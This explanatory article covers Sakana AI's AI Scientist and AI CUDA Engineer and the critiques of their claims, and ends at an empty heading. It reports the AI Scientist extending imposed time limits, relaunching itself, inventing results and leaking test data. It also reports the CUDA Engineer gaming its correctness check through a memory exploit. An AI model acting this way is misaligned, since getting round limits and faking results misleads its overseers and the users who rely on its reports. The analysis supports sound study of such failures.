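# Sakana AI's AI Scientist and AI CUDA Engineer, and how Ren Ito and the company presented them

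## Sakana AI, Ren Ito and the release of the AI Scientist in August 2024

David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded Sakana AI, an AI company in Tokyo, in July 2023. In August 2024 it released the AI Scientist, a system that uses language models to carry out machine-learning research from the first idea to the written paper. The AI CUDA Engineer, released in February 2025, uses language models to write faster programs for Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), the chips on which most AI runs. The AI Scientist sometimes edited its experiment code to get more running time, and outsiders found that the AI CUDA Engineer could fool the program that measured its results. Despite these problems, Toyo Keizai Online's *【Sakana AI CEOに直撃】 元Google研究者が語るグローバルAIの現在地* (2026) put the company's value at about 400 billion yen.

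Ha, the chief executive, previously led Google Brain's research team in Tokyo, and before that he traded derivatives and was a managing director at Goldman Sachs in Japan, according to Sakana AI's company page. Jones, the chief technology officer, co-authored *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design underlying today's language models. "Sakana" is Japanese for fish. Sakana AI (2026) reports that Ha explained the name at a company symposium in October 2026 by saying that intelligence lies in the school and not in the single fish.

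Ito trained in law, not research or engineering. According to a University of Tokyo speaker profile (2024), he received his law degree from the university in 2001 and joined Japan's Foreign Ministry the same year. He served at the embassy in Washington, worked on the security alliance with the United States and the trade agreement with the European Union, and interpreted for the prime minister. He moved to the World Bank in 2011, to the online marketplace Mercari in 2015 and to the British company Stability AI, as chief operating officer, in 2022. He held the same title at Sakana when both systems came out. The university's profile lists him as chief operating officer in October 2024, as do the slides that Sakana showed to a committee of Japan's economy ministry, METI (2025), on 13 February 2025. By mid-2026 he had become chairman, according to *Commissioner — Ren Ito*, a page from the ITU,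 the United Nations telecommunications agency.

Ito is not an author of either paper. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) has six authors, and Ha is the only founder among them. Sakana AI's citation for the AI CUDA Engineer paper also lists six names, and Ha is again the only founder. The researchers are therefore responsible for what the papers claim, and Ito's public remarks are an executive's account of his colleagues' work.

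### Some terms

A language model is an AI model trained on large amounts of text to write prose and code. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It takes an action, such as editing a file, receives the result and then acts again. Because the code an agent writes runs on a real computer, careful developers confine it to a sandbox, a closed environment that restricts what a program can reach or use.

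Evaluation code judges a system's results. For the AI CUDA Engineer, it checks whether a GPU program gives the right output and measures how long it takes. If the code has a gap, a system that searches for high scores may find the gap before it finds a good solution. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to capture. The AI company Anthropic compares an extreme form, in which a model alters its own training process, to an employee who hacks into the payroll system and adds a zero to their monthly salary.

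### From template to finished paper

The AI Scientist starts from a human-written template containing a small working experiment, a script that plots its results, and an empty paper in LaTeX, the typesetting system most machine-learning researchers use. Lu and colleagues prepared three templates. One trains diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. Another trains a small language model on Shakespeare and other text. The third is for studying grokking, the sudden jump in accuracy on new examples that some networks show long after fitting their training examples.

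A language model reads the template, proposes an idea with a title and a plan for the experiment, and rates the idea from 1 to 10 for interestingness, feasibility and novelty. Its instructions tell it to act as an ambitious PhD student. The same model then judges whether the idea is new by searching Semantic Scholar, a search engine for scientific papers, in up to ten rounds of queries. It drops the idea if it finds one too similar.

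Next, a coding assistant called Aider, which runs on the same language model, edits the experiment code to carry out the plan. An outer program runs the code and stops it after two hours. If the code crashes or runs out of time, the program returns the error to Aider, which gets up to four attempts. Aider sometimes tried to extend the time limit instead of speeding up the experiment. After each successful run, it reads the numerical results, takes notes in the style of a lab journal and plans the next run, up to five in all. It also writes the plotting code and a description of each plot, though it cannot view the plots because this version of the system does not process images.

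In the last step, Aider writes the paper, filling in the LaTeX file section by section from its notes, under instructions to use only real results. It also searches Semantic Scholar for references in up to 20 rounds. An automated reviewer, also a language model, then scores the manuscript. In the full design, the review goes into an archive that the model uses to generate its next idea. Sakana AI's launch post describes this as a continuous feedback loop that lets the system improve its output. Lu and colleagues did not use the loop in the runs they reported. They generated the ideas without waiting for reviews to save time, and report that the average scores did not suffer, which, if anything, suggests the reviews had not been helping much.

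### One generated paper

Lu and colleagues picked "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising" as their case study. It came from a run on the diffusion template with Claude Sonnet 3.5, an Anthropic model from mid-2024. Diffusion models usually make images, but the ones in this template only place points on a plane to form a circle, a line, two crescent moons or a dinosaur.

The idea was to split the denoising network into two branches. A "global" branch would read a point's two coordinates, and a "local" branch would read a version of them expanded to four numbers. A small additional network would set each branch's weight at each step. The model rated its idea 9 for interestingness and 8 each for feasibility and novelty, and the search found nothing it considered too similar. Aider then wrote the code, tried fixed equal weights, then learned ones, and refined the weighting network. The result was an 11-page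 manuscript with formulas, plots and a results table.

Its abstract highlights a 12.8% reduction in KL divergence, an estimate of how far the generated points stray from the real ones. That figure is for the dinosaur, where the divergence fell from 0.989 to 0.862. Lu and colleagues checked the main numbers against the logs and found they matched. They also liked the new plots, which showed how the weights changed during denoising and went well beyond the template.

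Lu and colleagues also acknowledge several flaws in the code and manuscript. The enlarging step does not in effect enlarge anything, because the code passes only two of the four numbers to the local branch. The manuscript lists the GPUs as V100s instead of H100s, a detail the system had no information about. It refers to "Run 2", a label from a log that readers don't have, and its bibliography has only nine entries. On the moons dataset, the divergence rose from 0.090 to 0.093, which is worse, but the manuscript lists this as a "3.3% improvement". Lu and colleagues also doubt the manuscript's explanation for the gains. They suspect that the two branches work like a mixture of experts, a common design in which sub-networks share the work, and that global and local features may have little to do with the gains.

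The results table shows another problem that their list omits. On the dinosaur dataset, the version with fixed equal weights scored 0.820, better than the 0.862 of the adaptive method that the manuscript promotes. Another run, which the manuscript describes only as an analysis of how the weights behave, scored 1.034, worse than the baseline. If that run did not change the method, the score varies by chance more than it improved in the result the manuscript promotes.

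The automated reviewer gave the manuscript a 5 and the verdict "Reject". Some of its objections were fair, including those about simple datasets, little theory and a training time that had roughly doubled. But the review did not mention the idle enlarging step, and it included a request for a clearer account of an "autoencoder aggregator", a component that appears nowhere in the manuscript. Lu and colleagues rated the system at about the level of an early-stage researcher who can carry out an idea competently but may not know enough to explain why it worked. That seems about right for this example, or perhaps a little generous.

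### The claims at release

In its launch post, Sakana AI made three claims that people later repeated: a full paper costs about $15 to generate, the automated reviewer has "near-human accuracy", and with the best language models the system can produce papers that this reviewer rates "Weak Accept" at a top conference.

The cost is the easiest to check. Lu and colleagues ran four language models on each of the three templates, with about 50 ideas per run. Added up over the templates, their figures come to this:

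| Language model | Ideas | Passed own novelty check | Experiments completed | Finished papers | Highest score | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 154 | 146 | 83 | 83 | 6 | $750 |
| GPT-4o | 154 | 136 | 69 | 45 | 5 | $900 |
| DeepSeek Coder | 154 | 125 | 93 | 90 | 5 | $30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 154 | 108 | 72 | 72 | 3 | $360 |
| Total | 616 | 515 | 317 | 290 | 6 | $2,040 |

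A little under half of the ideas became papers. Most of the rest failed at the experiment stage because Aider could not get the code to work, and many more of GPT-4o's failed because its LaTeX would not compile. Including the cost of failed ideas, a finished paper cost about $9 with Sonnet and $20 with GPT-4o, so $15 is a reasonable round number. These figures mainly cover language model fees. Lu and colleagues treat the computing cost of the experiments as negligible, since one machine with eight H100 GPUs handled nearly all of them in a week, and nobody counted the human work on the templates.

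The reviewer credited with "near-human accuracy" is GPT-4o with the guidelines of NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. It reads the text of a paper, writes five reviews, revises them and merges them into one. Lu and colleagues tested it on 500 papers submitted to another conference, ICLR, in 2022, and compared its verdicts with the real decisions. A reviewer that rejected every paper would have been right 59% of the time, so balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. It averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts with the share of rejected papers that it rejects. On this measure, the automated reviewer scored 65%, compared with 66% for humans and 50% for random guessing.

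That human figure comes from a different conference, NeurIPS 2021, where the organisers had two committees judge the same papers. It is also low, so matching it is a modest achievement. Measured against the real decisions, the automated reviewer accepted 31% of the papers that the conference had turned down, compared with 17% for human reviewers. It offset this by wrongly rejecting fewer good papers, 39% against 52%, but wrongly accepting papers is the worse fault in a tool meant to certify machine-written ones.

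Lu and colleagues name two more weaknesses in the test. GPT-4o may have seen the 2022 papers and their reviews in training, and the accepted papers were final versions while the rejected ones were first submissions. In a later version of the work, *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) reduced the first concern by testing an updated reviewer on papers from 2025, after its training data ended. It again reached 66% balanced accuracy, compared with 69% on older papers. But it accepted 52% of the 2025 papers that the conference had rejected, a larger share than before.

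"Weak Accept" corresponds to a score of 6, roughly the average for an accepted NeurIPS paper. Only one of the twelve runs, Sonnet on the diffusion template, produced any paper with that score, and the average in every run was between 2 and about 4. None of the ten papers that Lu and colleagues highlighted scored above 5. In their abstract, they refer to papers that "exceed the acceptance threshold", but the threshold is 6 and no paper scored higher. The launch post's narrower claim is true: at best, a few papers scored 6, as judged by the team's own reviewer, which accepts nearly a third of the papers that a real conference rejects.

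### The limits that the authors stated

Lu and colleagues were fairly open about these problems in the paper. They warn that the system may implement an idea wrongly in ways that are hard to spot, and they tell users to check the code by hand before trusting a result. The system runs few experiments per idea and seldom controls for a network's size or running time, so a new method can beat the baseline merely by being bigger. They suspect this happened in one of the generated papers they highlight, on writing styles in language models. The system also has trouble telling which of two numbers is larger, and it sometimes changes the measure of success, then compares the new result with a baseline scored on the old measure. On the language-modelling template, a few ideas "effectively cheat", in the paper's words, by leaking information about the text the model is supposed to predict. This amounts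 to reward hacking, whether or not anything in the system aimed at it.

The system occasionally made up results. An early prompt told it always to include ablation studies, which remove one part of a method at a time to see what each contributes. When it had not run any, it sometimes invented the whole table. Lu and colleagues say that explicitly telling the system to report only what it had observed fixed this, although the system still invented smaller facts, such as the hardware used. They generally advise treating its papers as hints for people to follow up and not taking the science at face value.

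The launch post has a shorter list of limitations: the system cannot see its plots, can implement ideas wrongly or compare them unfairly with baselines, and makes serious errors in evaluating results, such as misjudging which of two numbers is larger. The problem of invented tables and the advice not to take the system's output at face value appear only in the paper. The paper is also the only place that the company admits the released code had "minimal direct sandboxing" and recommends that anyone running it add containers, storage limits and restrictions on internet access.

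## The edited time limits and the debate over automated research, 2024 to 2026

In their paper's passage on safe code execution, Lu and colleagues describe three kinds of incident. In one run, the system added a line to the experiment code that relaunched the script, so each copy started another until someone stepped in. In another, it changed the code to save a checkpoint, a copy of the network in training, after each update, and the copies filled almost a terabyte of disk space. When an experiment ran past the time limit, the system "in some cases" tried to extend the limit instead of making the experiment faster. Lu and colleagues do not say how often this happened, so outsiders cannot tell how common it was among several hundred experiments.

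The same freedom to edit sometimes helped. The researchers had forgotten to create the output folder in the grokking template, and Aider, the coding assistant, caught and fixed the error in every run that ended in a paper. As with the longer time limit, Aider changed the code to get past something that kept the script from finishing. The researchers knew that the missing folder was a mistake and the time limit was a rule, but it is not obvious that Aider could have known this.

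### Which code the system edited

In its launch post, Sakana AI wrote that the AI Scientist sometimes tries to improve its chances by "modifying and launching its own execution script". Edwards (2024) covered the release for the technology site Ars Technica in *Research AI model unexpectedly modified its own code to extend runtime*. The body of the article is more careful than the headline and describes the system as "attempting to modify its own experiment code". An excerpt in Slashdot's *Research AI Model Unexpectedly Modified Its Own Code To Extend Runtime* has "modifying its own code" in the same sentence, so Ars Technica seems to have corrected the text but not the headline.

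The correction matters because "its own code" could refer to the language model, the runner (the outer program that enforces the time limit) or the experiment code. Aider's only job is to edit the experiment code, and the published evidence shows edits only to that code. A reader of the headline would probably picture an AI rewriting itself, or at least the program that controls it.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), who writes a newsletter on AI, took roughly that view in *Danger, AI Scientist, Danger*, posted on 15 August. He saw the three incidents, in which the system sought more compute, more storage and more copies of itself to write a paper, as a small case of instrumental convergence. This is the idea that systems with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as computing power, because those means help with almost any goal. He granted that the example was harmless and called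 that "the best kind" because it gives early warning of a real problem. He also thought that anyone who lets an AI write and run code should at least put it in a sandbox. Anders Sandberg, a researcher whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, was less sure about the convergence and thought much depended on how well the system understood what it was trying to do.

The most detailed objection came from the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a comment under Mowshowitz's post. He read the code that Sakana AI released and found no instruction to leave the time limit alone. The prompts do not mention a limit or explain that one program runs the experiments while Aider edits another. In the released version, the limit is in the program that runs the experiments, which Aider, as far as he could tell, cannot edit. But the screenshot that Sakana AI published shows a change to the experiment code, where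 the script checks how long it has been running. The released templates contain similar timing code without a limit. He inferred that an earlier version had kept the limit in the experiment code, in the file that Aider was supposed to change.

He traced the self-launch to an ambiguous prompt. It includes the statement that "we will run the command" that starts the experiment after each change, followed by an instruction in capital letters that the proposed change must use this command format. The first part means that an outside program will start the script, but a model could easily read the two parts together as a request to write the command into the script. The system's note in the screenshot fits this reading, since the reason given there is that the next experiment will then start automatically when the current one ends. As for the terabyte of checkpoints, nostalgebraist thought the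 system was simply being wasteful, since the extra copies did nothing for the experiment.

Another commenter compared the system to a junior engineer who raises a timeout to make a failing test pass because they think the goal is a green checkmark instead of working code. The commenter considered this misaligned behaviour whether the system understands the barrier or merely sees something in its way.

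nostalgebraist has the better argument about what the system did, though he acknowledged a gap in the evidence. The screenshots match nothing in the released logs, so the original code may have contained a note about the limit that nobody outside the project has seen. Even on his account, the system changed a limit that its developers wanted kept, since Lu and colleagues call the time limits "imposed" and describe the edits as a way of bypassing them. An agent need not be seeking resources to get around a limit in a file it has permission to edit. Developers can prevent this by keeping the limit outside that file, as the released version does.

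### The 2026 retelling

Cong Lu and Jeff Clune, who co-wrote the 2024 paper, returned to the incidents in August 2026 in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 stories about AI systems that surprised their developers. The story headed "The AI Scientist Breaks Out of Constraints" describes the system as running its code "within a controlled sandbox" and sometimes targeting the "evaluation sandbox" itself. But the 2024 paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing" and attributes the useful surprises to a "lack of guardrails".

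The two accounts are just about compatible. The 2024 wording refers only to sandboxing "in the code", so the team may have run everything inside an outer container that the paper does not mention. But a sandbox controls little if a script inside it can write nearly a terabyte, or keep launching copies of itself until a person intervenes. None of the incidents involved a script crossing from a sandbox to the outside, so "breaks out" suggests an escape that neither account describes.

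The retelling is again unclear about whose code the system changed. In one caption, Dharna and colleagues describe the screenshots as changes to the system's "own execution scripts" but place the self-launch "within the experiment script". They add the useful detail that the system raised the limit from two hours to four. They also write that the self-launching script crashed, whereas in the 2024 paper a person stopped it.

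This is odd because the collection sets out to verify the historical accuracy of its stories, and elsewhere does so with care. Dharna and colleagues explain, for example, that when the language model GPT-4 famously was reported to have hired a person to solve a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, researchers had suggested the hire and relayed the messages. In their AI Scientist story, they make no such correction and do not answer nostalgebraist's objections, which were two years old by then.

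### First judgements of the research

The other argument, over whether the papers were any good, began in the same week. In his newsletter, *Import AI 383*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2024) cited missing justifications, invented experimental details and overly positive readings of the results. He added that overly keen graduate students make the same errors all the time. Mowshowitz was harsher, arguing that medium-quality papers mostly have negative value, except as practice for people who will later write better ones, and that an AI system of this kind does not get that practice. One of his readers replied that most progress in machine learning comes from accumulating small improvements, many of them in such papers.

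Takagi and Maruyama (2024), in *"The AI Scientist" and some metascientific considerations*, questioned the system's autonomy as well as the quality of its work. In their view, it was carrying out a predefined, typical research workflow, since people still chose the research area, wrote the starting code and fixed the order of the steps. They expected people to use such systems by picking promising papers, checking and revising them, and taking responsibility for the result.

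One generated paper arguably had a good idea, which was to study grokking by measuring how far a network could be compressed. Months later a human-written paper, *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, explored what Dharna and colleagues call effectively the same idea, in more depth and with better execution. The AI Scientist's version had measured compression crudely, by counting the parameters above a threshold, and it included an invented plot. This fits the 2024 paper's advice to treat the output as hints, though it is a single case out of 290 papers.

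### Beel and colleagues' test, February 2025

Beel, Kan and Baumgart ran the system themselves for *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (2025). Baumgart, a third-year computer science student with strong Python and basic machine-learning knowledge, set it up and did the coding. The topic was how to make recommender systems use less energy. He wrote a template around a simple algorithm that predicts film ratings, gave the system two starting ideas and had it generate ten more with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024.

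Five of the twelve ideas (42%) failed because Aider could not get the code to run. This was in line with the original paper, in which Lu and colleagues reported that about half of the GPT-4o ideas that passed the novelty check failed at the same stage.

The novelty check performed worse, labelling all twelve ideas as new, including micro-batching, a well-known way of training on small portions of data at a time. Beel and colleagues attributed this to the search, which matches keywords and does not synthesise what a field already knows. Lu and colleagues had reported how many ideas passed their check, but that figure does not show whether the ideas were new.

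The seven experiments that ran were not reliable either. One tested e-fold cross-validation, which estimates a model's performance with fewer rounds of testing than the standard k-fold method, to save energy. The system was supposed to try two, three, four and five rounds, but it kept the number at two and never reran the standard method for comparison. The new method then appeared to perform better than the standard one, which it cannot do by design. In another manuscript, the system cited a drop in training time from 116 to 115 seconds as evidence of energy efficiency, although memory use had gone up.

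Four of the seven manuscripts contained wrong or invented numbers. The median manuscript cited five sources, most of them old, and one still had the placeholder "Conclusions Here". The built-in reviewer rightly recommended rejecting all seven but missed the most serious errors. Beel and colleagues also gave the reviewer ten human-written papers, five of which a conference had accepted. They report that it rejected nine, including four that the conference had accepted, and that the only paper it accepted was one the conference had rejected. These figures are slightly inconsistent, because the reviewer would then have rejected all five papers that the conference accepted. In any case, ten papers are too few to compare with the 500 in Lu and colleagues' test.

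Beel and colleagues compared the output to the work of "an unmotivated undergraduate student rushing to meet a deadline", but they were impressed by the price. The seven manuscripts cost $42 in model fees, or $6 each. Each took about 3.5 hours of human work, not counting five hours of installation. Sachs (2026), in *AI researchers are coming*, an article for the German broadcaster DW, later mistakenly gave the 3.5 hours as the time the AI needed. Beel and colleagues regarded the faults as technical problems that later systems would probably overcome. They used only one dataset, one template and one language model, so their test is better evidence of what went wrong than of how often it would go wrong elsewhere.

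### The workshop test, 2025

Mowshowitz had asked in 2024 why Sakana AI did not simply submit the papers to a conference. In 2025 the company submitted papers written by a new version of the system. *The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and Lu, 2025) describes this version, which drops the human-written templates and replaces the fixed sequence of experiments with a tree search. The system writes several versions of an experiment, runs them in parallel, marks those that fail as buggy, and either repairs a failure or builds on a promising success. A model that can process images now checks the plots.

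With the consent of the organisers and the approval of a university ethics board, the team submitted three generated papers to "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", an ICLR workshop on the limitations of deep learning that received 43 submissions in total. Reviewers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which ones, and they could opt out of reviewing them. One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the average acceptance threshold, while the other two fell short. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted the highest-scoring paper, but the team withdrew it, as it had decided in advance to do with every AI-generated submission.

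People chose the three papers, though no one edited their text. Lu and colleagues describe in *Nature* how they picked the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code carried it out correctly and that the formatting was right. They argue that without this filtering the system would still have produced the same three papers, along with others, at a higher total cost. That is true, but human experts checked whether the code did what the paper claimed, which the system's first version could not be trusted to do.

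The workshop also had a low bar, accepting 70% of its submissions against 32% at the main conference, so one acceptance in three is well below what an ordinary group of authors could expect. The team's own researchers reviewed the papers too, and judged one good enough for a workshop and none good enough for the main conference. The accepted paper reported a negative result, which was the kind the workshop had asked for. Even so, a generated paper had satisfied three reviewers who were watching for such papers, although Beel and colleagues had written that same year that the first version's manuscripts would probably fail at reputable venues.

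### The *Nature* paper and later systems

*Nature* printed the full account on 26 March 2026. Its main new finding is that better language models write better papers. Lu and colleagues ran the system with models from GPT-4 to Gemini 2.5 and had their automated reviewer score the papers. Scores were higher with newer models and when the tree search could run more experiments. With the more recent models, the average paper came close to borderline for acceptance at a workshop.

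In its announcement, Sakana AI called this "a clear scaling law", a term that usually means a formula for predicting performance from the amount of computing power or data. That description is generous, because release date accounts for about half of the variation in the scores, and each point on the graph averages only three or six of them. More importantly, the scores came from the team's own lenient reviewer. If that reviewer responds to fluent writing and tidy formatting, newer models would score higher even if their science had not improved. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) gives some reason for concern, since it concludes that another such tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, "cannot be trusted in isolation". The upward trend is probably real, given how much the underlying models improved over those years, but these scores are weak evidence of its size.

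Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system still has faults, including naive ideas, wrong implementations, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures. They write that it cannot yet meet the standard of top publications, or consistently meet even that of workshops. It also works only for experiments that a computer can run entirely.

Outside scientists were cautious. Jakob Macke, a professor of machine learning whom Sachs quotes, pointed out that not all scientists would count a workshop paper as properly peer-reviewed. Iryna Gurevych, a computer scientist, thought the greatest risk was that people would trust AI-generated results too much. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the neuroscientist Molly Crockett expect a "monoculture of science", in which researchers increasingly choose questions that AI handles well and stop noticing the errors that its methods share. Higher workshop scores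 would not resolve this last concern, which grows as the systems improve.

The AI Scientist's results from 2024 and 2025 are now out of date. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, September 2026) presented a Google system that beat the best human results on 86 of 107 research problems taken from recent publications. Inventing a method from scratch remains harder for AI systems. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) found that leading models, when asked to discover a new training technique, achieved at most 15% of the gain from one that human researchers had recently devised.

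## The AI CUDA Engineer's speedup claims and their correction, February to September 2025

Sakana AI released the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025, six months after the AI Scientist. The new system had a narrower job, and its results looked harder to dispute. People have to judge whether a generated research paper is any good, but code can test whether a GPU program produces the right numbers and measure how fast it runs. The reliability of the results therefore depended on this evaluation code, which had a flaw.

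### CUDA kernels and KernelBench

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. A CUDA kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on the GPU, such as multiplying two matrices, by splitting the work among thousands of threads. Most researchers never write kernels and instead build their networks in PyTorch, a Python library that calls a ready-made kernel for each operation.

The ready-made kernels are fast individually, but each one reads its input from the GPU's main memory and writes its result back, and the next kernel reads it again. A skilled programmer can "fuse" several operations into one kernel to avoid these intermediate reads and writes, but few people have this skill. The savings add up because the same kernels run over and over. *KernelBench*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, cites an estimate that ChatGPT alone uses over half a million kilowatt-hours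 a day, so even a 5% speedup saves significant energy and money.

KernelBench is the lab's benchmark of 250 PyTorch tasks: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations and 50 larger network architectures. For each task, an AI system has to write a kernel that gives the same output as the PyTorch code in less time. The speedup is PyTorch's running time divided by the kernel's.

### The four stages

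*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that first rewrites the PyTorch code. PyTorch programmers usually package a network as an object that stores its own weights, the numbers it learns in training. A language model turns this object into a plain function that takes the weights as inputs, and the system checks on random data that the two versions give matching outputs. The team added this stage because the models had trouble translating the object directly into CUDA.

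In the second stage, a language model translates the function into a CUDA kernel. The evaluation code compiles the kernel, runs it and compares its output with PyTorch's. If any step fails, the model receives a summary of the error and tries again, up to ten times. OpenAI's o1-preview translated about 92% of the tasks this way.

The third stage is an evolutionary search for speed. In each round, a mix of four language models proposes four new kernels. The prompt includes up to five earlier kernels that passed the check, sorted from slowest to fastest, along with measurements of where the time goes. Some prompts also include an instruction to combine the strengths of different kernels in a "crossover." After ten rounds and 40 kernels, the system picks the fastest one that passed the check. A faulty check is more dangerous here than in ordinary testing, because a kernel that skips the work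 and still passes will run faster than every kernel that does the work, and later prompts will then include it as an example to improve on.

In the fourth stage, the system searches an archive of kernels from earlier tasks for the most similar ones and adds them to the prompt. This helped it translate six of 15 tasks that had previously failed, although three of the six kernels ran at 0.03x or slower. The full archive holds about 30,000 kernels, about 17,000 of which passed the check. Producing a kernel cost about $15 in model fees and took less than two hours.

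A case study on ResNet-18, an image-recognition network, shows the search at its best. The first translation was barely faster than PyTorch, at 1.04x. Fusing an addition with the next step, which sets negative numbers to zero, raised this to 1.32x. Rearranging the threads and using the chip's fast shared memory raised it to 1.44x. These are standard techniques, so the gain is believable.

### The typical result and the peaks

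Lange and colleagues reported a median speedup of 1.52x over PyTorch, but this covers only the 186 tasks on which a kernel at least matched PyTorch. Over all 250 tasks, the median was 1.34x. They also compared the kernels with torch.compile, an optimiser that comes with PyTorch. On the 50 larger architectures, the median speedup over torch.compile was 0.92x, so the typical kernel there was slower than what a PyTorch user could get by switching on a built-in feature.

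The other claim, which drew most of the attention, concerns the best cases. Clark, in Import AI (2025), quoted the company's description of "speedups as high as 10—100x" for common machine-learning operations. Halfacree's (2025) headline, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, dropped the "as high as", which makes a peak sound like an ordinary result. Sakana AI's project page listed larger peaks of 381x for instance normalisation, which rescales data inside a network, and 147x for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which have only zeros above the diagonal.

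A week before the release, the AI evaluation organisation METR had published results on the same benchmark, KernelBench. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) reported that METR's agent achieved a speedup of 1.81x with OpenAI's o3-mini, and 2.01x when METR took the best model for each task. METR had removed tasks that it considered too flawed to be informative. Lange and colleagues knew this but kept all 250 tasks so that they could compare their results with KernelBench's own.

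Press reports added another misunderstanding. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a repost of a TechCrunch article from 21 February, describes a claim to speed up the training of AI models by up to 100x. But the system worked only on the forward pass, in which a network turns an input into an output. Lange and colleagues explicitly left out the backward pass, which training also needs to work out how to adjust each weight. Even if every number had been right, the paper would not have shown that a model could train 100 times faster.

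### Speedups from flawed tasks

The largest speedups in the paper are for a task called Conv3d-GroupNorm-Mean, at 112x in the tables and about 129x in one chart. The network applies a three-dimensional convolution, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then group normalisation, which shifts and rescales the numbers so that each group averages zero. It then multiplies the results by learned scales, adds learned constants called biases, and averages everything. If the scales are all equal, as they are by default in an untrained network, the normalised numbers cancel out in the average and only the biases are left, so the convolution doesn't affect the answer.

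A kernel listed at 112x on Sakana AI's leaderboard exploits this. It averages the biases without receiving the input data or the convolution's weights. Its answer is correct on the test but would generally be wrong in a trained network, where the scales differ. Lange and colleagues wrote that they had checked their top kernels for trivial or exploitative code, yet this one had one of the largest speedups.

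The speedup of about 57x for diagonal matrix multiplication has a milder problem, an inefficient baseline. A diagonal matrix has zeros everywhere except on the diagonal, so multiplying by it only requires scaling each row of the other matrix. The benchmark's PyTorch code performs a full matrix multiplication instead. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, that takes a billion multiplications when a million would be enough. The kernel really is faster, but a programmer could get much the same gain by rewriting one line of PyTorch.

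### How a kernel that does nothing can pass

The fault that embarrassed the company was in the evaluation code and not in the tasks. It let a wrong kernel pass as a correct one, roughly like this:

1. The evaluation code runs the PyTorch version, and the GPU writes the correct answer into a block of memory.
2. The program releases that block for reuse. To save time, it does not erase the contents.
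3. The new kernel needs space of the same size for its output and gets the same block, which still holds the correct answer.
4. The kernel finishes without computing anything, or after computing only part of the result.
5. The evaluation code reads the block, finds the correct answer and passes the kernel. The timer has recorded how long it takes to do almost nothing.

As a hypothetical example, suppose PyTorch needs 3 milliseconds for an operation and the empty kernel returns after 0.02 milliseconds. The evaluation code would report a 150x speedup. If a repaired kernel that computes the whole answer took 9 milliseconds, the true speedup would be 0.33x, meaning the kernel is three times slower than PyTorch.

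### The outside tests

Users of X began testing the published kernels almost immediately. Sakana AI later credited one of them, @main_horse, with identifying the exploit. According to the TechCrunch article, another user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the original code was "wrong in [a] subtle way". Beyer added that the team should have stopped to think when two runs of its benchmark gave "wildly different results".

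The Scrapbox notes page *AI CUDA Engineer* collects Japanese-language reactions to the episode. The AI researcher Shane Gu complained that the company had announced the system with great fanfare without doing even a basic sanity test. Another user, @kyo_takano, defended the team. He argued that the evaluation compared outputs as a stand-in for checking that two programs do the same computation, and that an earlier result slipped through in a way people could detect only afterwards.

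He is probably right that the memory problem was hard to predict, but the team could have noticed that something was wrong without knowing the cause, because a GPU has a known top speed. *KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, gives the example of multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices, which takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most about 990 trillion operations a second, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.138 milliseconds. Moving the data takes at least 0.029 milliseconds. A kernel that finishes in less than 0.138 milliseconds, the larger of the two times, has not done the work. The chip's top speed also limits speedups. If PyTorch already runs at half that speed, no kernel doing the same computation can be more than twice as fast.

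### The first corrections

The available version of the paper is still dated 20 February but includes a correction. Lange and colleagues thank @main_horse and write that the system had found a memory exploit which let it avoid the correctness check "in a small percentage of cases". They say they have made the evaluation code more robust "to eliminate such loopholes". This correction probably came before the public apology, because Halfacree's original article already mentions that the company had thrown out some results because the system had reused an earlier PyTorch run.

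The largest speedups no longer appear in this version. Instance normalisation, listed at 381x on the project page, is at about 4x in the paper's charts. Lower triangular multiplication, listed at 147x on the project page, ranges from 0.44x to 4.4x depending on the search settings. Its first working translation runs at 0.36x, close to the threefold slowdown in the TechCrunch article, although the article does not name the kernel that slowed down.

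The median speedup remained 1.52x over 186 tasks in both the paper and the project page. This is possible because a median hardly moves when a few extreme values shrink. But the same version of the paper still includes the 112x result for the kernel that averages biases, and the project page still listed speedups of 381x and 147x in May 2025.

In a statement on X, dated 22 February Japanese time on Scrapbox, Sakana AI admitted more than it had in the paper. It said that the exploit had worked "in a number of cases", that the system could also find "other novel exploits in the benchmark's tasks", and that the repairs had removed "many" of the loopholes. The company apologised for its oversight and promised a revised paper soon. It did not say how many kernels were affected, so readers cannot tell from the change in wording from "a small percentage" to "a number" how common the problem was.

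Ha then gave the newspaper Nikkei Asia a new estimate. According to Techmeme's summary of that story, *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, he said that preliminary results would be "closer to the 10% to 100% level". That corresponds to speedups between 1.1x and 2x, which is in line with the paper's median and METR's results and excludes the peak speedups entirely.

### The September 2025 paper

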